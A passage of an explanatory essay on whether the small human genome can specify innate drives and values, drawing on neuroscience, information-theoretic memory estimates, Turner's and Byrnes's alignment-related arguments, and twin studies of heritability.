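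A genome can also build an animal that gets information from elsewhere. Chance during development adds detail, but this detail is not usually helpful in itself, and experience is a much better source. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, compares learning with natural selection. Selection adds information to a genome through the deaths of animals with worse variants, while an animal that learns can discard a bad guess and survive, so learning can take animals beyond the limits on genetic information. Krakauer argues that learning has its own limit, since learned behaviour cannot be more complex than the reward signals that shape it. Those signals depend on the world as well as on the reward function, so an animal with a short reward function can still learn a great deal in a complicated world.

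Migrating birds show how little information the genome may need to supply. A contributor to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), a collection of short essays, found it hard to imagine that a bird could inherit anything as detailed as a star atlas, since a typical bird probably has fewer than 50,000 genes. Earlier experiments by the American ornithologist Stephen Emlen suggest that some birds don't need to. He raised young indigo buntings under a planetarium sky that rotated around the star Betelgeuse instead of the Pole Star, and when the time came to migrate they treated Betelgeuse as north. The birds apparently inherit a tendency to use the point around which the night sky turns as a guide, and learn the nearby star patterns by observation.

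### The "gene shortage"

The argument over how much a small genome can do is older than the term "genomic bottleneck". In *Human Natures* (2000), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that people have too few genes to control their behaviour in detail, which he called a "gene shortage". The Human Genome Project's first draft, published in 2001, estimated that people had only about 30,000 genes, and the current count is lower.

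People have only about three times as many genes as fruit flies, and many of the extra genes appear to be duplicates. In *Genes and Cultures*, Ehrlich and Feldman (2003) found it hard to credit marriage, charities, sonatas and hydrogen bombs to so few additional genes. They thought that genes had helped to build a large, flexible brain, and that the environment, above all culture, had shaped most of the interesting behaviour.

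The number of genes is a poor measure of how much a genome can specify. Genes work in combination, so ten marker genes that can each be on or off can distinguish 1,024 types of cell, and 37 would be enough to give every neuron in the brain its own label. Evolution can also produce a different brain from nearly the same set of genes by changing the sequences that control them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist then at New York University, replied to Ehrlich in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). According to Simpatico's review, Marcus argued that genes provide options, and that the environment and the products of other genes influence which options a cell takes. One gene can therefore set off a long cascade of others. The collection from Edge describes a gene called *pax-6* that launches a cascade of about 2,500 genes to build an eye. When the Swiss biologist Walter Gehring activated it in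 a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there. The cascade doesn't get around the limit on bits, because the 2,500 genes still have to contain the instructions for an eye. But a single small change can put a complicated structure in a new place.

Marcus also argued that the brain develops in the same way as the rest of the body. Ehrlich and Feldman had themselves observed that there aren't enough genes to control the growth of each column of cells on the left and right sides of the spine, and that growth depends on feedback instead. Yet people normally grow a fairly straight spine, so genes can closely control the result even when there are too few to control each cell.

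Ehrlich and Feldman anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that a few genes might in theory start a process that led to millions of behaviours, as a mountain stream can form a complicated delta when it reaches a plain. But then evolution could hardly change one behaviour at a time, because altering the stream would alter the whole delta. A change to one gene usually affects several traits, and selection for one gene can also spread its neighbours on the chromosome.

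A genome with n bits of genetic information cannot contain more than n independent yes-or-no choices. This argument is better than the one from the number of genes, and it agrees with the limit on outcomes. The constrained part of the human genome could hold up to about 490 million bits, so even if only a small fraction of them affect the brain, there is room for many separate adjustments. The n-bit limit doesn't exclude a few thousand inherited preferences, though it does exclude a separate inherited instruction for each of a person's friends or favourite songs.

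The psychologist Steven Pinker, who taught Marcus, wrote in *The Slate's Last Stand*, a chapter of his book *The Blank Slate* (2002), that the brain's complexity "has to come from somewhere". He thought that the environment couldn't be the only source, because it doesn't determine what an animal should try to achieve. The same surroundings can support animals that build dams, migrate by the stars or write sonnets. The brain's complexity alone doesn't show that much of it is innate, since a simple learning rule can absorb a great deal of complexity from experience. Pinker's argument about goals is stronger, because even an animal that learns almost everything needs something innate that makes some outcomes count as successes.

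Pinker (2004) also distinguished what people innately have in common from how individuals innately differ, two questions that the debate often confused. Ehrlich and Feldman first presented the gene shortage as a reason to doubt that genes explain much of the difference between people, but their comparison with fruit flies concerns abilities that nearly all people share. A limit on the total information in the genome matters mostly for these shared abilities. Differences between people need very little information by comparison, since only a few megabytes separate one person's genome from another's.

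Both sides claimed support from the same research on monkeys' fear of snakes. Ehrlich and Feldman cited work by the psychologist Susan Mineka and her colleagues as evidence that monkeys mostly learn this fear. Edward Hagen, an evolutionary psychologist who commented on their paper, replied that laboratory-raised monkeys in these studies readily learned to fear toy snakes, but not toy rabbits or flowers. Marc Hauser and Richard Wrangham, in another comment, described the innate part as a disposition to fear snakes after seeing another monkey react to one with fear. If so, a monkey's genome doesn't need to list dangerous species. It may need only a rough cue that makes long, thin, winding things easy to fear, and the monkey can learn the fear itself from other monkeys' reactions.

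## How a genome could specify what an animal wants

Premise 3, that only part of the information in the human genome describes drives, is almost certainly true. But nobody knows how large that part is, and there may be no way to distinguish it from the rest.

### The share of the genome that concerns drives

Adding up the lengths of the genes that affect drives would not show how much of the genome specifies those drives, because few genes have a single use. Roughly four-fifths of human protein-coding genes are active somewhere in the brain, and most of those are active in other organs too. In rats, for example, one set of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, produces oxytocin, a small signalling molecule. The neurons release some of it inside the brain, where it encourages friendly and sexual behaviour. They also release it into the blood, where a steady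 level makes the kidneys excrete sodium and short pulses make a nursing mother's milk flow. A mutation that disables the oxytocin gene affects all three functions, so there is no principled way to divide the gene's letters between a social drive, the kidneys and nursing.

Control sequences are also hard to sort, even though some act in only one tissue. The human genome has hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, of enhancers, which are stretches of DNA where gene-controlling proteins gather. Many enhancers can influence the same gene, and Quanta Magazine describes matching them to genes as "far from straightforward".

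The formula that Hledík and colleagues use for traits gives a cleaner definition of D, the number of bits that describe drives. Under this definition, one letter of DNA can count towards several traits, so the bits for drives, kidneys and nursing may add up to more than the total for the genome. D therefore can't be calculated by subtracting the bits for other traits from 61 MB.

### Cell types and lines of code

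The best evidence about the size of D is indirect and comes from the variety of cell types in the brain. Biologists have recently sorted brain cells into types by which genes each cell has switched on. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review article that has not been peer reviewed yet, draws on several atlases that sort the cells of the whole mouse brain into thousands of types. Most of the variety lies deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few neighbouring regions. The cortex has far more neurons but largely repeats the same types from one area to the next. An atlas of the adult human brain, published in 2023, also shows high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain, which contain the brainstem.

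The review explains this pattern with Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised January 2026), he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, cerebellum and amygdala. Its connections start out more or less random and become useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "Steering Subsystem" of reactions that evolution shaped directly, including the reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly describes the cortex as a learning machine that starts out much like an untrained neural network.

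If this is right, the learning part of the brain can grow by repeating the same cells, which takes little new genetic information. The human cortex has doubled in size compared with the chimpanzee's in about six million years. New innate reactions take more genetic information, because each needs its own inputs, outputs and often its own kind of cell.

The atlases are solid evidence that the deep regions are more varied, but the explanation for this is less certain. The review thanks Byrnes for the idea of the subsystems, so its agreement with him is not independent support. Many of the cell types also have nothing to do with drives. Swallowing, for example, needs a brainstem circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in the right order and keeps food out of the airway.

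A count of cell types also doesn't reveal how many bits it takes to specify each one. Byrnes's guess that the inherited reward circuitry would fill a few thousand lines of simplified code is an attempt to fill this gap, and it rests on working through particular circuits. The best understood is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that drives eating. Its main rules are short:

- An empty stomach releases a hormone called ghrelin, which makes the neurons more active.
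- Fat cells release leptin, and the gut releases another hormone after a meal. Both make the neurons less active.
- Active neurons signal to the brainstem that the body is undernourished. Mice starve if researchers destroy these neurons, but eat again if an injection into the brainstem imitates the missing signal.
- The same neurons dampen the brainstem's response to injury, so a hungry animal tolerates more pain while it looks for food.

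Byrnes has low confidence in his estimate for the hypothalamus. At a generous 1,000 bits per line, 3,000 lines would take about 375 KB, or 0.6% of the 61 MB that the constrained part of the human genome could hold. Anatomy suggests even smaller numbers. A 2019 study led by the neuroscientist Larry Swanson divided the rat hypothalamus into 130 regions, 65 on each side, and found 7,982 of the 16,770 possible connections between them. A table with a yes or no for every possible connection would take about 2 KB. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* puts the number of specialised cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem at many hundreds or low thousands. Listing 20 innate connections for each of 2,000 groups would take about 55 KB.

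All of these figures are incomplete. A line of code such as "increase pain tolerance" doesn't include the machinery that produces pain, and a table of connections omits their chemistry and strength. But even ten times the largest figure would be only about 6% of 61 MB, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The harder problem is connecting drives to the right things in the world.

### A drive wired to a sensor

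A genome can most easily specify a want when the body has a sensor for the thing the animal should want. For example, some cells on the tongue have a receptor that binds sugar. Nerve fibres carry their signals to a taste centre in the brainstem, where circuits help to make the taste rewarding. The tongue, the nerve and the taste centre are arranged the same way in every normal embryo, so growing fibres can find their targets.

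In the early 2000s, Charles Zuker's laboratory engineered mice whose sweet-sensing cells also carried a receptor for a synthetic drug that ordinary mice ignore. The engineered mice were strongly attracted to the drug. Evolution had attached the reward to a type of cell, so whatever activated those cells became desirable. Conversely, cats have lost a working copy of one gene for the sweet receptor and are indifferent to sugar.

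Sensors can also be more complicated than a taste receptor. Mice run for cover when a dark shape expands overhead, which in nature is often a diving bird. According to Byrnes, the circuit that detects the shape is in the brainstem, separate from the visual cortex. He thinks it has to be separate because the visual cortex learns its patterns from experience. Even if some neurons there come to respond to expanding dark shapes, their position will differ between mice, so the genome cannot specify a connection from them to the running circuit.

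Most senses have two processing systems, one that learns and one that does not. The neuroscientist David Linden cites this as an example of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that an animal needs fixed detectors for its fixed reactions but also benefits from learning patterns its ancestors never met, such as the smell of one particular tree. In fruit flies, smell signals similarly go both to a region that learns and to one that handles innate responses.

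### A drive that needs learning

A newly hatched chick needs to stay close to its mother, but its genome can't contain a picture of one particular hen. Chicks solve this by imprinting. They hatch with a rough preference for hen-like or moving things, and during a short period early in life they learn the appearance of whatever they follow, which in a farmyard is almost always their mother. Chicks that hatch among people may follow a person instead, and some young birds have imprinted on gliders.

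Experiments by Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues in the 1980s showed that chicks' preference for hens is separate from the preferences they learn. Chicks that had never seen a hen preferred a stuffed hen to one whose parts had been scrambled, and the head and neck mattered most. Damage to one region of the forebrain greatly weakened chicks' learned preference for a red box but had little effect on their preference for a stuffed hen.

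Imprinting therefore needs very little genetic information. The genome supplies a crude detector and a period of learning, and the decoder supplies the hen, because nearly every chick hatches beside one. Human infants may have a similar system. Byrnes cites work by Morton and Johnson suggesting that a brainstem mechanism draws newborns' attention to faces, which would give the cortex many faces to learn from.

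### Turner's argument about learned concepts

Imprinting starts with something a simple visual detector can pick out. Many things that people care about, such as death, status or a partner's fidelity, have no such sensory mark. Turner's 2022 essay on the genome and human values argues that evolution could not have attached rewards to these directly. With death as the example, the argument has four steps:

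1. People are not born with a concept of death. They learn it as part of a general understanding of the world.
2. The brain cells that come to represent the concept depend on a person's experience and on how their brain happened to develop, so their location isn't predictable.
3. To make the thought of death frightening in itself, an inherited circuit would have to connect to those particular cells.
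4. So the genome can't directly specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear.

Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about family, seeking power, being cheated and another person's higher status. He infers that the inherited machinery is fairly simple, mostly learning processes and rewards for things the senses can detect, and that concern for family or fear of death develops from these indirectly.

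Turner presents three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. The genome may reach learned concepts by a method that AI developers could also use. It may reach them by a method that developers can't copy. Or it may not reach them, which would put most interesting mental events out of its direct reach. Turner chose the last. He at first put the chance of an inherited circuit that detects thoughts about other people at under 4%. After a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he estimated an 8% chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events, and he later lowered this to 3%.

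Turner lowered it because of a 1950s criticism of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who had called chicks' pecking innate. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman replied that pecking could be traced to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. This is weak evidence for Turner's conclusion, because every chick develops inside an egg. Those movements are therefore part of the normal decoder, and selection can shape a behaviour that depends on them.

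Byrnes raises a related worry, which he calls the symbol-grounding problem. Inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem process signals such as blood sugar, and nothing in them corresponds to debt, grades, popularity or soy sauce. Yet people feel ashamed of debt and proud of popularity. For each such feeling, Byrnes asks how a learned concept could have come to influence an inherited reaction.

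### Why a longer genome would not help

Turner's problem is about addressing and is separate from the limit on bits. Suppose someone had to write an instruction to pay a reward to a town's baker before the town existed. They couldn't give the baker's street address, however long the instruction, because the street would not exist yet. But they could write "pay whoever sells bread", which is short and would work.

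A genome a thousand times as long could specify every connection in a newborn's brain and still give no location for a concept the child will learn at age five. The extra length would help only if it built the concept in, so that the child didn't have to learn it. Conversely, choosing one concept out of a million takes only 20 bits, so a small genome could point to many learned concepts if it had some way to locate them. Evidence that the genome is small therefore neither supports nor undermines Turner's argument, and solving the addressing problem would not raise the limit on bits.

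### Ways around the problem

Some of Turner's readers replied that the genome doesn't need an address, because it could identify a concept by example. One imagined a genome that stores a few pictures of trees. Once the brain has learned about the world, some process would find the neurons that respond most strongly to all of the pictures and attach a reward to those neurons. Ten black-and-white pictures of 32 by 32 dots would take only 1.3 KB. For death, the genome could store more general cues, such as that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. The cues would only have to fit death better than they fit any other concept in the brain.

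The shard theorists answered that people's concepts are too varied for this. Cultures understand death differently, and adults often have to explain to children that it isn't a long sleep. If the fear were inherited, one would expect children to acquire it as soon as they grasped the concept. The shard theorists also think the fear needs no special explanation, because death prevents people from getting nearly everything else they want. People would also hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal, though evolution never prepared them for that. The defender of stored examples replied that the core of the concept is the same everywhere, since even people who believe in ghosts expect a dead lion to stop attacking them. He agreed that fear of death might come from other fears, and he expected evolution to have specified only a few concepts in this way.

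The variation between cultures doesn't refute the proposal, because rough cues could pick out somewhat different concepts in different brains. But if ordinary planning already explains why people avoid death, there is no need to assume an inherited fear of it. Nobody in the exchange identified a brain process that searches for the best-matching neurons, either.

Concepts might instead form in predictable places. The signal for something hot touching an elbow arrives at a known location, and related concepts might form near one another. Enough of these relationships could fix the position of every concept, much as someone who knows where a few cities are can map the rest from a table of distances. Turner had already argued against this. The brains of people born blind are organised very differently, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. If that concern depended on a circuit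 that checked one location, blindness should disrupt it.

The evidence from blindness is mixed, because some regions of cortex seem to keep their role without sight. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked people born blind to feel models of faces, their brains responded in roughly the same area that responds to seeing faces in sighted people. But a region of cortex contains millions of neurons, so a predictable region is still far from a predictable location for one concept.

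Ilya Sutskever raised the same puzzle in his interview with Patel in November 2025. He could see how evolution made people want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical that the nose detects. No sensor detects social standing, and the brain has to infer it from many clues, yet nearly everyone cares about it. He had no explanation for this. He had considered the idea that evolution recorded a location in the brain, but rejected it because children who lose half of their brain to surgery still develop the usual regions in the other half.

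The proposal closest to imprinting is that rough early detectors are enough. An inherited circuit responds to something that usually goes with the right concept during a certain period of development, and the learned concept gradually takes over. Sexual attraction might begin with innate responses to bodies and faces, while another innate response reduces attraction to whoever was most familiar in childhood. This would explain why relatives who grow up apart don't show the usual aversion, and why pictures can arouse people. Anger at a table one has walked into could be a similar error by a rough detector for being wronged.

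Turner accepts that the genome can work through the senses in this way, so he doesn't see imprinting as a counterexample. He asks what the rough detector for "someone is cheating me" could be, and why it would so reliably make people want to punish cheats. This is a fair challenge for the more abstract cases. But whether the genome specifies a value "directly" depends heavily on what that word means. If a sensory detector reliably leads people to care about their families, evolution has in an important sense specified that concern, even though no inherited circuit contains the concept of a family.

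Other respondents argued that animals had circuits regulating hunger, fear and mating long before the cortex existed, and that the newer parts of the brain learned to predict what those circuits would do. On this view, the sight of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off an old bodily reaction, and the brain learns to connect the two. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that such links extend to abstract concepts.

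### Learning to predict innate reactions

Byrnes has developed this last idea into a specific mechanism, which Adam Marblestone presented to Patel as an answer to Sutskever's question. Marblestone's main example is a spider:

1. Something small, dark and fast moves towards a person's skin. A simple visual system below the cortex detects it, and the person flinches. The flinch is unpleasant, so it also acts as a negative reward.
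2. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing in the moments before it.
3. One thing the cortex represents is the learned concept of a spider, so the predictor comes to respond to that concept.
4. Later, someone says "There's a spider on your back". The concept becomes active, the predictor responds, and the person feels alarm before seeing anything.

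The genome specifies where the predictor is and which innate reaction trains it, and both can be the same in every brain. Learning then finds the relevant neurons, as Turner's readers had wanted their search process to do. This avoids the addressing problem because the genome doesn't have to contain the location of the spider concept. Patel objected that nobody had trained the predictor on the spoken sentence. Marblestone replied that the predictor receives abstract concepts as input, so it can respond to anything that activates them, including a book about spiders.

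He thinks the same mechanism works for social feelings. If he gives a bad description of a theory by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, he may feel embarrassed at the thought of LeCun listening. Evolution could not build in information about LeCun or podcasts, but it could build in crude signals that another person is friendly, hostile or important. The neurons in the cortex that matter for friendship are then the ones that help predict those signals.

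One difficulty is that a predictor should also unlearn. If people keep talking about spiders and nothing ever crawls on anyone, the word should stop causing alarm, and often it does. Byrnes suggests that in some cases the inherited circuits accept a prediction as correct unless something clearly contradicts it, which would allow a fear or shame to last for years without the original trigger. This is plausible, but it makes the theory more flexible and so harder to test. Marblestone himself calls the work "very speculative" and says it is hard to name the exact next experiment.

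### Social instincts

Loyalty to a friend is a harder case than fear of spiders, because it requires caring about what happens to someone else. Byrnes argues that all motivation, including the motivation to be fair or kind, ultimately comes from inherited drives. He describes knowing people he considers high-functioning sociopaths, who could explain what honour and justice require but had no wish to act accordingly. He infers that understanding a moral concept doesn't supply the motivation to follow it, and that such people lack some of the usual social drives. His examples are personal impressions, though they fit clinical descriptions of psychopathy.

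Some medical evidence also suggests that deep regions of the brain contribute to complex feelings. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* lists cases in which electrical stimulation in or near the midbrain and hypothalamus made patients feel despair, shame or déjà vu, or become recklessly generous. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. The human cases are few, and they don't show that the feeling originates at the point of stimulation, because the current also affects the regions connected to it.

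In posts from 2024 and 2025, Byrnes sketched how a drive to care about others might work. Innate detectors for faces and voices train a predictor that responds whenever a person is thinking about someone else. Other predictors learn to respond to the person's own pain or pleasure. Because people use much of the same concept of pain for themselves and others, these predictors also respond somewhat to a friend's pain. An inherited circuit combines the two signals and makes the friend's suffering unpleasant, or an enemy's suffering pleasant. When the other person's feelings are about oneself, the same circuit makes their approval rewarding. Byrnes calls these effects "sympathy reward" and "approval reward", and thinks the latter explains much of people's concern with status and norms.

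Such a circuit might need very little genetic information. If it had 50 connections between cell groups, and specifying the two ends of each took about 20 bits, the circuit would need about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Even at Kimura's slow rate, natural selection could have added several circuits of that size in the few million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split, provided that they could use predictors and detectors that older animals already had. This could explain how social desires evolved as quickly as they seem to have, which is part of Sutskever's puzzle.

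However, nobody has found the circuit. Byrnes says that researchers don't yet know how the brain implements any of the drives behind altruism or sympathy, and that the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem may turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess". The estimate of 125 bytes assumes that his sketch is roughly right and that nearly all the supporting machinery already existed.

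## Whether a small genome shows that human values are mostly learned

The claim that human values are "mostly learned" can mean three things. It could mean that most of the information in a full description of someone's values came from experience. It could mean that when two people want different things, the cause is usually their experiences and not their genes. Or it could mean that most of a person's values would be different if they had grown up in another family or country.

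The wish for money shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Nobody inherits information about banknotes, so what adults know and feel about them came from experience. Yet nearly everyone who grows up in a society that uses money comes to want some, and being raised by different parents would rarely change that. Genes may still help to explain why one person works weekends to earn more while another prefers the time off.

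The limits on the genome are relevant only to the claim about bits. They cap how much information evolution could have supplied, and under Premise 5, the rest comes from learning. They are irrelevant to why people differ, because a few megabytes can record all the genetic differences between two people. They also don't settle the claim about upbringing, since a few strong drives might lead to much the same values after any normal childhood.

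### Four million words

Even the claim about bits doesn't follow from the limits alone. Yudkowsky estimated that selection can maintain only 25 MB, far below the genome's storage capacity. He withdrew the estimate, but if it were right, 25 MB would still hold about four million words of plain English, or forty long novels, at about six bytes a word including the space. That limit would force people to learn their values only if describing those values took more than 25 MB, and nobody has measured how much it would take.

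Byrnes's 5,000 likes would take up very little of the 25 MB. "I like the river near my old flat, especially in the evening, because I had my first kiss there" is about 20 words long, and 5,000 sentences of that length come to 600 KB, or 2.4% of the total.

DNA is not English. The sentence about the river is short because the reader already knows what rivers, evenings and kisses are, but a developing embryo does not. The comparison shows only that 25 MB is a lot of space compared with the lists people have in mind when they call the genome small.

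Drives probably get only a small share of the 25 MB. If 3,000 lines of code, or 375 KB, are enough for the inherited reward circuitry, then D is smaller than the 600 KB list and Premise 4 holds. But this conclusion depends on a guess about circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it would be no stronger or weaker if the human genome were ten times as long.

### How much a person learns

Another way to test Premise 4 is to ask how much information people take in over a lifetime. Apart from accidents of development, an adult's values can't contain more bits than the genome and experience together supplied.

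Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much a normal adult retains from experience. He worked at Bell Communications Research, a company with close ties to the laboratory where Claude Shannon founded information theory, and he treated memory like a telephone line that carries messages from the past to the future. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the method:

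1. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables.
2. Minutes or days later, they answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory.
3. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material, to allow for lucky or intelligent guesses.
4. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent on the material.

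Landauer found that people retained close to two bits per second from every kind of material he tested. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would take in about three billion bits in 70 years. Landauer's various estimates, some of which allowed for forgetting, were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB. Merkle thinks this is accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, and points out that it omits skills such as riding a bicycle. The estimate also omits most of what matters for values, because the tests measured whether people could recognise a tune, not whether they had come to love it.

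Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated an upper limit on how much a person can learn in a lifetime. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, produces about ten characters per second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the rest of the text makes it easy to predict. Memory champions are not much faster. One memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which is 226 bits, in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Someone who learned at 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 GB.

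The ceiling depends on the assumption that the brain doesn't absorb much more than this unconsciously. Zheng and Meister argue that it doesn't, citing an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Because the kittens tilted their heads, the stripes they saw covered about 40 of the possible 180 degrees, so their brains could have learned at most log₂(180/40), or roughly two bits, about the range of angles. This estimate is convincing for one simple statistic, but a baby learning its mother's voice and face learns more than that. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out the brain's constant unconscious control of the body.

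### What it takes to know a language

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made the most detailed estimate of this kind for a single area of knowledge. They measured learning as the number of bits needed to pick out what an adult speaker knows from everything a child might have had to learn. Their best guess for an English speaker is 12.5 million bits, and they think the true figure is between 0.8 million and 41 million.

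| Part of the language | Best guess, in bits |
|---|---|
| Sounds | 750 |
| Pronunciation of words | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 697 |

The figure for grammar comes from 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English. Mollica and Piantadosi counted the possible ways of grouping the words of each sentence into phrases. A three-word sentence has two, so choosing between them takes one bit, while an 11-word sentence has 16,796 and takes 14 bits. The total for all 111 sentences is 697 bits, which would fit in about 350 DNA letters, although grammar is the part of language that scholars have argued about most in debates over what is innate.

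Word meanings account for nearly all of the total. The best guess assumes that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that each meaning is a position in a space with 300 dimensions, at about one bit per dimension. The lower estimate assumes, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor did, that children are born with all the concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which. There are 40,000! ways to pair 40,000 words with 40,000 concepts, and specifying the right one takes about 554,000 bits, less than a twentieth of the best guess. So the amount a child has to learn depends heavily on what the child is born with.

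Mollica and Piantadosi's work shows that a trait being small enough to fit in the genome is no evidence that it is innate. English takes up about 1.6 MB, so it would fit into Yudkowsky's 25 MB about sixteen times, but children still have to learn it. A baby adopted from Korea into a Swedish family grows up speaking Swedish. Languages change too fast for genes to keep up, and children always have adults to learn from, so selection doesn't favor encoding a particular language in the genome. A value could likewise take very few bits to describe and still be learned.

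### Comparing the estimates

| Quantity | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|
| English, Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.6 MB |
| Yudkowsky's withdrawn limit on the genome | 2 × 10⁸ | 25 MB |
| Most that the constrained 8.2% of the genome could hold | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 61 MB |
| Lifetime memory, Landauer | 10⁹ | 125 MB |
| Storage capacity of the genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 750 MB |
| A century of learning without sleep, Zheng and Meister | 3 × 10¹⁰ | under 4 GB |
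| Capacity of the brain's connections, Zheng and Meister | 5 × 10¹⁴ | about 50 TB |

Cannell's claim that most of the mind's complexity is learned rested on a figure like the one in the bottom row. But a brain could use its connections very wastefully, and Zheng and Meister think it has about 10,000 times more capacity than it ever needs. Landauer also thought people hold far less than their brains could store, and suggested that this surplus helps them retrieve facts flexibly. He estimated that an adult remembers only about twice as many bits as the constrained part of the genome could hold.

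The claim about bits is still very likely true of the mind as a whole, because much of the constrained DNA is needed to build the rest of the body. Whether it is true of a person's values depends on how much of their memory those values take up, which nobody knows.

The estimates do rule out some guesses about V, such as Byrnes's guess of millions or billions of lines of code. At 1,000 bits per line, the same as for the reward circuitry, a million lines would equal Landauer's estimate of everything a person remembers. A billion lines would exceed Zheng and Meister's ceiling about thirtyfold. Either each of his lines carries very little information or the true number is nearer the low end of his range.

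A rough calculation shows how uncertain V remains. Suppose a person has 40,000 concepts, one for each word or idiom, and likes or dislikes each of them to one of 16 degrees. Recording this takes four bits per concept, or 20 KB in total. But values depend on context, since someone may like dogs and like restaurants without liking dogs in restaurants. One yes-or-no preference for every pair of concepts would take 800 million bits, or 100 MB. Few people can have formed that many separate opinions, so most of the pairs must follow from some shorter rule. The real figure could be almost anywhere between 20 KB and 100 MB, a range that includes Yudkowsky's 25 MB.

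### Why learned values need not vary

People everywhere can learn the same things if they have the same drives and grow up in surroundings that are alike in the ways that matter. For example, nobody is born knowing about fire, but fire is hot in every country and burns hurt every child, so people everywhere learn not to put their hands in it.

Values may work the same way. Every child depends on a few adults for years, meets people who return favours and people who don't, and learns how it feels to be left out. If Byrnes is right that people inherit sympathy reward and approval reward, these would turn such experiences into loyalty and a dislike of cheats in most people.

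Selection can act on values that people learn this way. Suppose some ancestors found a companion's approval slightly more rewarding than others did, their children therefore grew up more loyal, and loyal people had more descendants. The genes behind the stronger reward would spread, although each child would still have to learn who deserved loyalty. Turner denies that the genome can point to learned concepts, but he accepts that evolution could and did select genomes that develop into minds inclined to care more about their own group.

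This process requires similar surroundings. Miller lists social media, video games and television drama as things that now take up many hours a day and do nothing for survival or reproduction. These are new surroundings for drives that are presumably old.

### Twin studies

Evidence on the claim about differences comes mostly from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason. In the simplest version of the calculation, r₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, and

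heritability = 2(r₁ − r₂)

Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, applied this method to the opinions of American twins on 28 issues, such as school prayer and property taxes. On an index that combined all the issues, they attributed 43% of the differences between people to genes, 22% to the environment that twins share, and the remaining 35% to everything else, including measurement error. These shares imply a correlation of about 0.65 between identical twins and 0.44 between fraternal twins. For party membership, genes accounted for only 14% of the differences and the shared environment for 41%. Parents seem to pass on party membership more effectively than the opinions that usually go with it.

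These figures are typical. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined 2,748 publications on twins, covering 17,804 traits, and found an average heritability of 49%. Most of the traits were physical or psychiatric, but some concerned social values. *The heritability of human values* cites a review that found a heritability of about 40% for political values, and an analysis of 134 studies that found the same for personality.

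Twin studies make assumptions that can fail. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this affects the twins' opinions, the method overestimates heritability. Couples also tend to share political views, so fraternal twins are more alike in the genes that affect politics than the method assumes, which leads to an underestimate. Few specialists think these errors account for all of the measured heritability, but no single estimate is very reliable to within ten percentage points.

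Heritability concerns differences between people, so it reveals almost nothing about what they have in common. Genes give people two legs, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero, because people with fewer than two have usually lost one through accident or disease. If everyone inherited the same fear of snakes, its heritability would be zero too. The argument from genome size is about the genetic information behind the basic drives that everyone shares, which twin studies can't measure.

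A highly heritable trait can still change with the environment. Differences in height within a wealthy country are about 80% heritable, but South Korean women born in 1996 were on average about 20 cm taller than those born a century earlier, mainly because they were better fed and healthier. Attitudes can change faster. Gallup polls found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and about 70% did by the early 2020s, though the population's genes hardly changed in that time. A twin study in either year would have compared people living in the same country at the same time, so whatever shifted the average would not have counted as an environmental influence.

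The same restriction applies to the common finding that the family people grow up in makes little difference to their adult traits. Because that finding compares families within one society, it is evidence that moving a child to the house next door would change little, but much weaker evidence about moving the child to another continent.

### Miller's critique and the replies

Miller used the heritability of values as evidence against shard theory's assumption that most circuits in the brain start out largely random and get their content from learning. He listed traits for which behavioural geneticists had found some heritability, including tastes in food, sexual jealousy, attitudes to dishonesty, religious belief and willingness to take financial risks. He argued that a theory in which people inherit only a few crude reward circuits, the same in everyone, could not explain why these traits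 are heritable.

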